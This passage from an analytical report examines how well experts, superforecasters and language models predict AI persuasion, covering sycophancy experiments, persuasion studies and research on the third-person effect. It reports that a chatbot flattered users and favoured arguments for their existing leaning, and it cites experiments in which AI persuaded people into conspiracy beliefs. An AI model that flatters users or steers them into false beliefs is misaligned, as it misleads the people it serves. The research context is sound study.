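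None of these reasons is a finding about how persuasive the models were, so forecasters who said 5% and 90% can both still believe they would have been right.

### The same forecasters on other risks

The survey had three similar questions about other risks in OpenAI's framework, and Epoch AI scored all of them. The last column gives the squared error of the median forecast, which is its Brier score on that question.

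| Would OpenAI's rating reach this level? | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats: High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy: Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion: High | 40% | Not scored | – |

The average score over the three scored questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the question about weapons. In their explanations, many respondents doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Some also expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report a higher risk.

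That question nearly went unscored too. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark it ambiguous because the new framework tracked biological and chemical risks separately from nuclear ones, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. Without that question, the average would have been 0.14, much better than guessing. The forecasters' record on OpenAI's ratings therefore depends heavily on how Epoch AI handled a change the question hadn't provided for.

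The rise in all three ratings is weak evidence that 40% was too low for persuasion as well. One company made all three decisions within a year, and two of them were rises from Low to Medium. The persuasion forecast was about a rise to High, on a standard that no published test measured.

### The wider record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of other kinds of AI progress have mostly been too low. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters (people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. "Persuasion" in the name refers to participants persuading each other, not to persuasion by AI. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other participants'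 forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, published a review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which covers four measures of AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

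Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, by contrast. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were also no more accurate than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

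More recent forecasts of AI abilities have repeated the error. In late 2025 the median member of an expert panel predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. That is some reason to take Altman seriously on AI's abilities, but his forecast has no date, so its timing can't be checked.

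Forecasts about society have been more mixed in their accuracy. The AI Digest respondents were close on several tests of AI ability. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected three AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

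This record applies only loosely to persuasion. The effect of a conversation in an experiment depends partly on AI ability, which forecasters have tended to underestimate. The effect on a country's opinions also depends on what millions of people notice and care about, where the AI Digest respondents' forecasts were too high. Experience with other AI forecasts is therefore a reason to raise estimates of the effect in experiments, but not estimates of the effect on a country's opinions.

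Even for experiments, the adjustment should be small. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in under two years. Persuasive effects have grown far more slowly, by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and they depend on the listener as well as the model. A correction large enough to fix the mathematics forecasts would therefore badly overshoot if applied to forecasts of persuasion.

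Better evidence may not come soon, at least from the AI Digest survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which describes the survey's successor, lists benchmark scores, revenues, uplift (how much AI helps people do a task) and public opinion as topics, but does not mention persuasion.

### Turning Altman's forecast into a question

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, warns in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that a forecast is only as good as its question, and that prediction markets sometimes settle on a technicality unrelated to what people thought they were betting on. To avoid that, whoever writes the question has to decide in advance what will count. The persuasion half of Altman's forecast could become "In an experiment published in 2027, will AI be more persuasive than professional human persuaders, by at least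 2 percentage points, one month after a conversation?" The question writer would then need to define the terms.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through a paid survey panel and randomly assigned to an AI or a human |
| Model | The average of all AI models tested that the public could use at the time, with no limit on length or speed |
| Comparison | People who have worked for at least a year as paid persuaders, such as canvassers or salespeople |
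| Outcome | Average agreement with a policy stance on a 0 to 100 scale; the published estimate counts, whatever its margin of error |
| Delay | 25 to 35 days after one text conversation |
| Source | The largest such experiment from the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of the debater study |
| Fallback | The largest such experiment from any other research group; if there is none by 31 December 2027, the question is void |

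Each of these choices can change the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans was 8.7 pp among people who started out fairly opposed to a stance (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 pp among those fairly favourable to it (at the 75th). A study that recruited only opponents would therefore be more likely to produce a yes. The model row uses an average because the best of six models in one experiment probably leads partly by luck. The row also rules out limits on length and speed, which were enough to eliminate AI's lead over the coached debaters.

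The threshold that leaves the answer uncertain depends on how long after the conversation the effect is measured. AI's immediate lead over canvassers was 5.9 pp, so a question with a 2 pp threshold at that point would almost certainly resolve yes. In the earlier one-month follow-up, 36% to 42% of AI's effect remained. If human effects fade at the same rate, the 5.9 pp lead would shrink to about 2.1 to 2.5 pp after a month, just above the threshold.

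Chance matters a great deal when the expected result is that close to the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the lead over canvassers ran from 4.3 to 7.5 pp. With the same precision and a true lead of 2.3 pp, an experiment would produce an estimate below 2 pp about 36% of the time. Even someone who knew the true lead should therefore give a yes only about a 64% chance. A higher or lower threshold would make the answer easier to predict but less informative.

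The source rows address the problem that left the AI Digest question unscored. They list a second source, use the largest experiment so that nobody can pick a favourable result from ten small ones, and state what happens if no experiment appears. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a suitable experiment and, if there is one, a 60% chance that AI clears the threshold. The correct forecast is 30% if a missing experiment counts as a no, and 60% if it voids the question. The 30% is lower because it also depends on whether researchers publish a suitable experiment, while the 60% depends only on how persuasive AI is.

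Checking Altman's claim about the order of events requires a second question, about when superhuman general intelligence arrives. The organisers of the 2022 tournament faced a similar problem with artificial general intelligence, so they asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it existed. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The answer depends on one man's opinion, but anyone will be able to check it. A forecaster could likewise name a judge for superhuman general intelligence and replace "well before" with a specific interval, such as two years.

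## Asking experts: how well they predict persuasion experiments

People who study or practise persuasion have a mixed record of predicting experimental results. They predict some behavioural experiments well, especially when their answers are averaged. But political professionals can barely tell which messages will persuade the public, and in the most direct test involving AI, most researchers got the direction of the effect wrong. The chatbot in that test gave advice and wasn't instructed to persuade anyone. There seem to be no published expert forecasts for the large experiments in which AI was meant to persuade people, such as the contest with the debaters.

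### What 249 researchers expected from AI advice

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Many people worry that this pushes users further in whatever direction they already lean. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this by giving 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them standard problems in economics. In one, the participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The money sent would double, but it had a 10% chance of getting lost.

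Participants first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat of about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or a chat with a version told to make them feel confident in their leaning. Participants made their final choice afterwards.

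The outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations. If AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap should widen. Conlon and Schwardmann call this widening divergence and a narrowing of the gap convergence.

They also described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the results. Of these, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap between people who leaned towards the higher option and people who leaned towards the lower one. The chatbot instead narrowed the gap by 0.216 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The first group came down by 0.113 and the second went up by 0.103. Senior researchers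 did no better than junior ones, and computer scientists did no better than economists.

### Why the forecasts face a smaller number

Conlon and Schwardmann compare the forecasts with a different estimate, −0.134. This estimate adjusts for differences between participants and between tasks, but that adjustment alone only moves the figure from −0.216 to −0.207. Most of the change to −0.134 comes from three tasks that offered just two options, such as cooperating or defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

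Two-option tasks can produce convergence even when the advice doesn't push people in a consistent direction. Suppose 95% of the people who lean towards cooperating would cooperate without any advice. A chat can hardly raise that figure but can easily lower it, so even advice that made a few people switch at random would bring the two groups closer together. For these tasks, the survey therefore described the outcome to experts as how certain people were that an option was right for them, which leaves more room to move in both directions. Measured the same way, the result is −0.134.

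That is the fair number to score the forecasts against, and it is more than a third smaller than the headline result. Both estimates have the same sign, so the choice affects the size of the experts' error but not whether they got the direction right.

### How wrong the experts were

The survey may have understated how well the experts can forecast. It asked whether the chatbot would be sycophantic just before it asked about people's choices, which drew attention to a reason to expect divergence. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that the error might have been smaller without the earlier question.

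The forecasts were also conditional. Respondents estimated the effect three times, supposing that the chatbot was sycophantic, neutral or the reverse of sycophantic. The published comparison uses the sycophantic forecasts, which can be scored because the chatbot did turn out to be sycophantic. But the question was easy to misread. Respondents were meant to estimate the effect of a chat with a sycophantic AI compared with no chat, and a hurried respondent could have estimated the effect of sycophancy itself, for which divergence is the right answer. The extra-sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.033 standard deviations, so the added sycophancy cancelled most of the convergence that the ordinary chatbot produced.

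Only 2.4% of respondents, about six people, correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy would work against this. Almost three quarters of those who correctly predicted convergence wrongly expected it to happen because sycophancy would backfire.

Respondents could then forecast each of the 30 tasks, with a chance of winning a $100 gift card for accuracy. Only 110 started, and 94 finished. On average they expected divergence in every category of task, including those with a correct answer. These were the keener respondents, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what the other 139 expected. The dropout doesn't affect the 82.3%, though, because all 249 answered that question.

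These weaknesses make it hard to say how large the experts' error was. They are less likely to explain why four in five experts chose the wrong direction, although misreading could explain some of those answers.

The experts understood the AI better than they understood its users. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning. But the other 38% were on the opposite side, and users may not have thought of some of them. The chats also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, but the researchers didn't assign how often people used AI, so other differences between the groups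 could be responsible.

Anyone who surveys experts about AI persuasion should therefore ask separately what the AI will do and how people will respond. These researchers were right about the AI's behavior but wrong about people's responses, and a single question about the overall effect would have hidden this.

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the result may not hold for politics or other subjects tied to people's identity. It also comes from three-minute chats, so it can't show how using an ordinary chatbot for a long time affects people's views, which is what worries Altman.

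### Picking the most persuasive message

Campaigns pay professionals for their judgement about what to say. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested that judgement in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, using messages unrelated to AI. They measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

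Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Practitioners had a better sense of how small the effects usually are, whereas laypeople overestimated them. Once the researchers adjusted for this, practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue improved accuracy.

Some of this may be due to noise in the results. The experiment collected 67,215 observations, or about 390 per message, which is too few to rank messages with similar effects reliably, so even a forecaster who knew the true effects would have appeared to make mistakes. Still, a large advantage for practitioners over the public should have been visible across 172 messages.

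In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) also conclude that it is difficult to tell in advance which advertisements will persuade people, and that experiments help. They analysed a large archive of campaigns' own advertisement tests and found that common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive had limited power to predict which ones worked, and that this power varied with the context.

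In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, the humans said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is a weak test of which approach works, but it gives no sign that they knew how to pick a more persuasive one.

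Experts probably have the same difficulty choosing instructions for an AI. Practitioners made this kind of judgement badly, so an expert's ranking of eight prompts by persuasiveness deserves little weight until it is tested, even if the expert is confident.

### What experts predict well

Experts did much better in an older experiment on motivation. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes. The groups had different reasons to make an effort, such as a payment per hundred points or a comparison with other workers. The researchers gave 208 academics the results for three groups and asked them to forecast the other 15.

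The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts was much more accurate than relying on one.

A simple model shows why. Suppose all experts share a bias *b*, and their individual errors scatter around it independently with a standard deviation *s*. The expected squared error of the average of *n* experts is

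$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If experts share a bias of 3 percentage points and their individual forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 5, one expert's forecast has an expected squared error of 34. Averaging five experts' forecasts lowers this to 14, and averaging twenty lowers it to about 10. It never falls below 9, however many people answer, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias. A larger survey of the same kind of researcher would therefore not have corrected the forecasts about AI advice, where most respondents made the same mistake.

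Non-experts were worse at predicting how hard people would work but just as good at ranking the groups. An individual's ranking typically had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true order, whether that person was a professor or an online worker. The online workers' combined ranking reached 0.95, higher than the experts' 0.83. DellaVigna and Pope think non-experts tend to misjudge the overall level, which affects every estimate but doesn't change their order. Broockman and colleagues also found that laypeople misjudged the overall level, but hardly anyone in their study could rank the messages.

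The motivation experiment was probably easier to forecast because the forecasters had three real results to calibrate against, and because the treatments included different rates of pay, which have fairly predictable effects. Messages on the same political issue give forecasters less information on which to base a prediction.

In the motivation experiment, citations, academic rank and work on the specific topic didn't predict experts' accuracy. The experts expected highly cited colleagues to do better and doctoral students to do worse, but neither happened. Accuracy on one simple question about pay was a more useful guide because it predicted accuracy on the other questions, especially among non-experts.

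The later *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers many more subjects, analysing 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again informative, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

### The belief that conspiracy believers won't listen

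Some expert forecasts are implicit. For years, many psychologists thought that evidence would do little to change the minds of people who believe in conspiracy theories, because such beliefs meet psychological needs, such as certainty or control. This view implies that a conversation full of counter-evidence will have little effect.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory they accepted and their reasons for accepting it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence that addressed those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later, although most of AI's effect on policy attitudes disappears over a longer period.

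The result has held up in later experiments, including one by Boissin and colleagues (2025) with 955 people. In that experiment, the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. Three of its five authors also wrote the original study, so it is not an independent replication. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them.

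Nobody can score the implicit forecast properly because it didn't include a number. It was wrong if it meant that evidence makes almost no difference, but closer to the truth if it meant that most believers would still believe after one conversation. A fall of 20% takes someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100, which is still on the believing side.

The old view was also based on earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs, which mostly used short, general messages, while the AI could answer each person's own reasons at length. Experts who generalised from those attempts may have judged such messages correctly and erred only in assuming that a conversation would do no better. When an expert forecasts a small effect of AI, it helps to know what kind of persuasion the studies behind that forecast used.

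In the experiments on conspiracy theories and AI advice, people responded to information against their initial view more than experts had expected. The experts' errors otherwise look like opposites, since one group thought people too stubborn and the other thought them too easily flattered. Two cases are too few to establish a general bias, but they are a reason to check whether a forecast allows for people learning something.

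### Language models as forecasters

Researchers now use language models to predict experiments in two ways. A model can simulate the answers that a variety of participants would give with and without the treatment, and the difference between the two sets of answers is the forecast. It can also estimate the effect directly from a plan of the study.

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used the first method. GPT-4 simulated representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. In an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Many of the studies had not yet been published when GPT-4's training data ended, so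 it could not have remembered those results.

Forecasts can correlate highly with results and still get the effect sizes wrong. For example, forecasts of 4, 8 and 12 percentage points correlate perfectly with actual effects of 2, 4 and 6, but are all twice as large. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, where they simulated three foreign-policy experiments. The simulated participants moved in the same direction as the real ones, but the size of an effect could be wrong. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. The original experiments date from 2022, so the models' training data may have included the findings.

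The second method has produced better evidence on size. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Vivalt also compared the models' average squared error with that of two simple rules on the same questions.

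| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1, the oldest model tested | 0.030 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Each gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 did so 65% of the time. People usually do much worse when they give such ranges for factual questions.

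None of this tests forecasts of AI persuasion. A typical effect in Vivalt's sample was about 0.2 standard deviations, judging by the squared error for predicting no effect. The open conversation about basic income in Velez and colleagues' study had an effect of 0.36, and errors may be larger for effects of that size. Vivalt's studies also had unusually detailed plans, which may have made them easier to forecast, and she didn't ask people to forecast the same results.

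Even so, language models are a sensible addition to an expert panel because they cost little and can answer hundreds of questions. But asking one model a hundred times is more like asking one expert than asking a hundred. When Vivalt repeated the requests, the new forecasts had an average correlation of 97% with the old ones.

### When to ask experts and when to run a pilot

A pilot, or small trial run of the experiment, is often the better choice because detecting large effects takes few participants. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 21/*d*² people in each of two groups, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. Suppose answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 15 points after allowing for people's first ratings. Detecting the effect of a chat that moves people by 13 points then takes only about 28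 people per group, while telling apart two messages whose effects differ by 1 point takes about 4,700.

A forecaster who wants to know whether a new chatbot can change minds in a ten-minute chat should therefore run a pilot before consulting an expert panel. But a small pilot is nearly useless for choosing between two similar messages, and evidence from campaigns suggests that expert opinion is too. In that case, the forecaster can either pay for a large experiment or accept that the difference is too small to be worth knowing.

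Pilots also help researchers plan the main study. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI and human persuaders tried to influence people's answers to a quiz. Using assumptions from a pilot, the researchers calculated that they needed 1,050 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. If the true effect had been half as large, they would have needed four times as many people for the same chance of detecting it.

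Experts are most useful when a pilot would be impossible or slow, for example because the model doesn't exist yet or the trial has to follow people for a year. It also makes sense to collect forecasts before any large experiment, even one that will soon provide the answer, because they show how surprising the result is and which forecasters to trust next time.

Experts should see the design and a few results from comparable studies, as they did in the motivation experiment. They should answer on their own before any discussion, so that one person's mistake doesn't spread to the rest. The survey should ask for the overall effect before it raises possible mechanisms such as flattery. A handful of experts is enough to remove most of the random variation in the forecast, and after that, adding people with a different background is better than adding more people with the same one.

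The simple average is a good default. If the forecasters have a record on similar questions, the more accurate ones can count for more, but seniority and confidence are poor reasons for extra weight. DellaVigna and Vivalt also recommend shrinking forecasts to correct for the usual overestimation. If a panel's past forecasts averaged 10 points and the results averaged 7, the correction would multiply its next forecast by 0.7. That factor should come from questions about AI persuasion where possible, because a correction based on weaker treatments could make an accurate forecast too low.

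A forecaster who has both an expert panel and a pilot study can combine their estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by its squared standard error. Suppose the experts predict an average effect of 8 percentage points, with a typical error of 4 points on past questions, and the pilot finds an effect of 13 points with a standard error of 2. The pilot gets four times the panel's weight, so the combined forecast is 12 points.

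## Judging how easily other people are influenced

Anyone forecasting how persuasive an AI will be has to judge how other people will respond, as did the experts who mispredicted the effect of AI advice. Most people believe that others are easier to influence than they are. Older experiments suggest that they are mostly wrong about themselves, because they estimate attitude change in others fairly well but notice little of their own. However, people greatly underestimate how many strangers will agree to a request made in person. Nearly all of this evidence comes from research on human persuasion, and it's uncertain how well it applies to chatbots.

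### The third-person effect

In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), W. Phillips Davison used the term "third-person effect" for the tendency to think that a message influences other people more than oneself. He also argued that people act on this expectation, so a message can have consequences without persuading anyone. For instance, a government might ban a leaflet that would not have changed anyone's mind.

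*The Third Person Effect* (Monck, 2007) quotes one of Davison's examples, from surveys of Americans in 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes to Jews in the United States. But in one of the surveys, more than half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse.

Researchers have since found the same pattern for news, advertising, pornography and political messages. A meta-analysis of 121 estimates from 32 studies put the average gap between judgements of self and others at *r* = 0.50, which psychologists usually consider large. The gap was wider among students than in other samples. *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* (Tiedge et al., 1991) reported that almost 90% of survey respondents in two cities in the American Midwest thought the mass media had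 less influence on them than on other people. More educated respondents rated the influence on others higher, but not the influence on themselves.

### Why the gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong

The gap between how much people think a message influences them and how much they think it influences others doesn't by itself show that they exaggerate the gullibility of others. It is therefore not enough reason for a forecaster to lower an estimate of how far AI will move the public. Suppose 100 people read the same leaflet, and each says it moved them by 2 percentage points and the others by 8. The gap is 6 points whether the leaflet's true average effect was 2 points, 8 points or something else.

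| Actual average change | Error in estimates for self | Error in estimates for others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pp | None | 6 pp too high |
| 5 pp | 3 pp too low | 3 pp too high |
| 8 pp | 6 pp too low | None |
| 12 pp | 10 pp too low | 4 pp too low |

Each of the 100 people is one of the "others" the rest are judging, so the two sets of estimates should have the same average. They don't, so at least one set must be wrong, and only measuring how much people actually changed can show which. If the leaflet moved people by 12 points, a forecaster who lowered the estimate for others would make it less accurate.

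Even if 90% of people say that a message moved them less than average, they may all be right. Suppose a leaflet moves 10 people by 50 points each and doesn't move the other 90. The average change is 5 points, so the 90 are right to say that it moved them less than average. They would be wrong to say that it moved them less than the typical person, who didn't move either. Forecasters who ask about "other people" should therefore specify whether they mean the average change or the change in the typical person.

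### Comparing perceived change with actual change

Davison wondered whether people underestimate effects on themselves more than they overestimate effects on others. Early studies gave conflicting answers. In a 1991 study by Gunther, some participants read a negative article about an American police chief and others did not. The difference between the two groups' attitudes was taken as the article's actual effect. Readers also rated how much the article had changed their own and others' opinions. Their ratings for themselves were closer to the actual effect, which suggests that they exaggerated the effect on others. A similar 1988 study of defamatory messages had found the reverse.

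Douglas and Sutton (2004) point out in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* that these studies measured attitudes on one scale and perceived change on another. A reader who says an article changed their opinion by "+2" has not necessarily moved two points on the attitude scale, so the two numbers can't be subtracted from each other.

Douglas and Sutton avoided this by using the same questions throughout. After reading a persuasive text, participants rated how much they agreed with a set of statements now, how much they had agreed before reading, and how much their classmates agreed at each of those times. The difference between the ratings for the two times gave the perceived change. To measure the actual change, the first study compared participants' ratings with those they had given a week earlier, and the next two used a randomly assigned control group that read nothing. The classmates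 were the participants themselves, so the researchers could check the guesses about others.

Douglas and Sutton later used the same method on conspiracy theories about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. In *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories* (2008), half of 96 British students read a list of supposed oddities about the crash that killed her. The table converts the results of all four experiments from a seven-point scale to percentage points.

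| Text | Actual change | Perceived change in self | Perceived change in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 7.5 pp | 1.2 pp | 5.5 pp |
| In favour of fossil fuels | 8.5 pp | 3.0 pp | 9.0 pp |
| Against fossil fuels | 9.5 pp | 5.8 pp | 11.7 pp |
| Conspiracy theories about Diana | 15.5 pp | 2.5 pp | 11.8 pp |

On average, the texts moved people by about 10 points. Participants thought the texts had moved others by 9.5 points and themselves by 3. They underestimated their own change least when the text argued against fossil fuels, perhaps because that was a respectable view to adopt, or because that experiment recruited a different kind of participant.

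Memory seems to explain much of the error. In the Diana experiment, the control group's average agreement with the conspiracy theories was 1.75 out of 7. Those who had read the list averaged 2.68, but they put their earlier view at 2.53, so they mistook most of the change for an opinion they already held. People have no such memory of their classmates' earlier views, so they must infer the change from a theory of how persuasion works.

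In *Behind the third-person effect*, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland found that people judge effects on others by a simple rule that more exposure means more influence, but judge effects on themselves by a more complex, conditional model. The simple rule could work well in an experiment, where everyone reads the text. It could produce forecasts that are much too high for a whole country, where a message may reach very few people even if it is available to everyone.

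The evidence that people accurately judge how much others are influenced is also less certain than the evidence that they misjudge their own influenceability. Douglas and Sutton concluded that people were right about others because their estimates did not differ significantly from the actual change, but small samples often fail to detect real differences. The results of the Diana experiment are compatible with anything from a slight overestimate to an underestimate by about half. The first gun-control study had no control group, so something other than the text could have changed opinions during the week. Across all four experiments, however, estimates for others were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while estimates for oneself were always too low.

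People estimated the change in others' opinions more accurately than the opinions themselves. The students who read about Diana thought their classmates' agreement had risen from 2.42 to 3.13, and both numbers were well above the true averages. A forecaster could therefore predict the change in support for a policy accurately and still be wrong about the share of people who support it.

The standard survey question about influence may not measure these judgements. In 2004, Douglas and Sutton also asked participants how much the text would influence themselves and others, as most studies of the third-person effect do. The gap between the two answers correlated at 0.40 with the gap calculated from "before" and "now" ratings in one experiment, and barely correlated with it in the other two. If someone says the public would be influenced "a lot", it isn't clear how to convert that answer into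 a forecast in percentage points.

### Requests that people find hard to refuse

Studies of direct requests have found that people make a different mistake and underestimate how often others will agree. For *If you need help, just ask* (2008), Flynn and Lake had participants approach strangers with requests such as borrowing a phone or filling in a questionnaire. Participants first estimated how many people they would have to ask. They underestimated the chance that a stranger would agree by as much as 50%. Lake, now publishing as Vanessa Bohns, reviewed the later research in *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (2016). By then, participants had approached more than 14,000 strangers and had underestimated compliance by 48% on average. If 60 strangers in 100 would agree to a request, a typical requester would expect about 31.

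Bohns attributes the error to the awkwardness of refusing. The person asked feels that saying no would be rude or would let someone down, but the requester is too worried about being refused to notice this. Requesters make the same error when they ask for something that people ought to refuse. *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work* (Bohns and Flynn, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants asked others to vandalise a library book. Many objected but did it anyway, and the participants had underestimated how many would agree.

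The most famous failed prediction of this kind concerns psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. About 65% continued to the highest voltage. According to Bohns and Flynn, Milgram had described the experiment to outsiders, who predicted that about 0.1% would. Other researchers have collected higher predictions, including an average of 38.9% in one case, but these were still well below the actual rate.

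People asking to borrow a phone were predicting the response to their own requests, but in Milgram's experiment the people making the predictions weren't the ones giving the orders. Outsiders can therefore underestimate compliance too, which matters for AI because the forecaster is usually an outsider. The 65% obedience rate is a poor guide to what a chatbot could get people to do, however, because the experimenter was a scientist in the same building and participants had already agreed to take part in his study.

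### Which kind of influence a chatbot resembles

The two sets of findings may differ because they concern different types of influence. A mass message has to change what people believe, whereas a request in person can work because refusing is embarrassing, which observers easily overlook. Bohns and Flynn also suggest, but have not tested, that people who see others as objects without a will of their own overestimate their influence over them. A forecaster who pictures "the public" as a mass might make this error more readily than someone about to ask a particular stranger for a favour.

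But the distinction between mass messages and personal requests can't be the whole explanation. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had students make the same personal request face to face or by email, using scripts as similar as possible. In the first experiment, each of 45 students asked ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire. In the second, the strangers had already agreed to fill in a short questionnaire for a dollar, and the students asked them to proofread a document without pay.

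| Request | Predicted to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, face to face | 51% | 72% |
| Questionnaire, by email | 55% | 2% |
| Proofreading, face to face | 63% | 78% |
| Proofreading, by email | 59% | 35% |

Students predicted nearly the same compliance for both channels, but actual compliance differed enormously, so they underestimated it where it was high and overestimated it where it was low. They knew that refusing would be easier by email but didn't realise how little strangers would trust an emailed request.

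Part of the error in the email predictions arose because some recipients probably never read the first request. The second experiment reduces this problem because it counts only people who had responded to the email and completed the paid questionnaire. Among them, 35% agreed to proofread, so the students' predictions were still 24 percentage points too high, down from 53. The 35% is rough because it comes from only 44 people, whose answers the researchers resampled to stand in for 210.

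A chatbot that contacts strangers is like the email in that people can ignore it without embarrassment. They often do, as with the advertisement that led to a conversation with 0.9% of its viewers. Forecasters are likely to overestimate the response unless they look up response rates for similar invitations.

The comparison is harder once a conversation is under way, because a chatbot answers at once and can repeat a request, as a person can, but it has no face and people don't need to spare its feelings. The large rise in petition signatures after talking to an AI shows that people will act on a chatbot's request, but not necessarily because they found it awkward to refuse. The AI also raised three times as much in donations as professional canvassers when both had to ask by text, which would be surprising if embarrassment were the main cause.

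No study seems to have compared predicted with actual compliance for requests from a chatbot. Until one does, it would be a mistake to double a forecast of AI's influence merely because people underestimate compliance with requests made in person. A better use of this research is to forecast separately how many people will start a conversation and how many of those will do what the chatbot asks. A forecaster whose two numbers barely change with the channel is probably repeating the students' error.

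### The feeling of being immune

Forgetting only partly explains why people give low estimates of their own susceptibility. People also tend to see others' behaviour as the product of temptation and social pressure, but see themselves as freely following their own intentions, according to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. In an example described by Bohns and Flynn, researchers hung notices on doors in a Californian community. Notices about what the neighbours were doing reduced energy use more than notices about the environment. When the researchers surveyed a second community, people rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least likely reason for their own.

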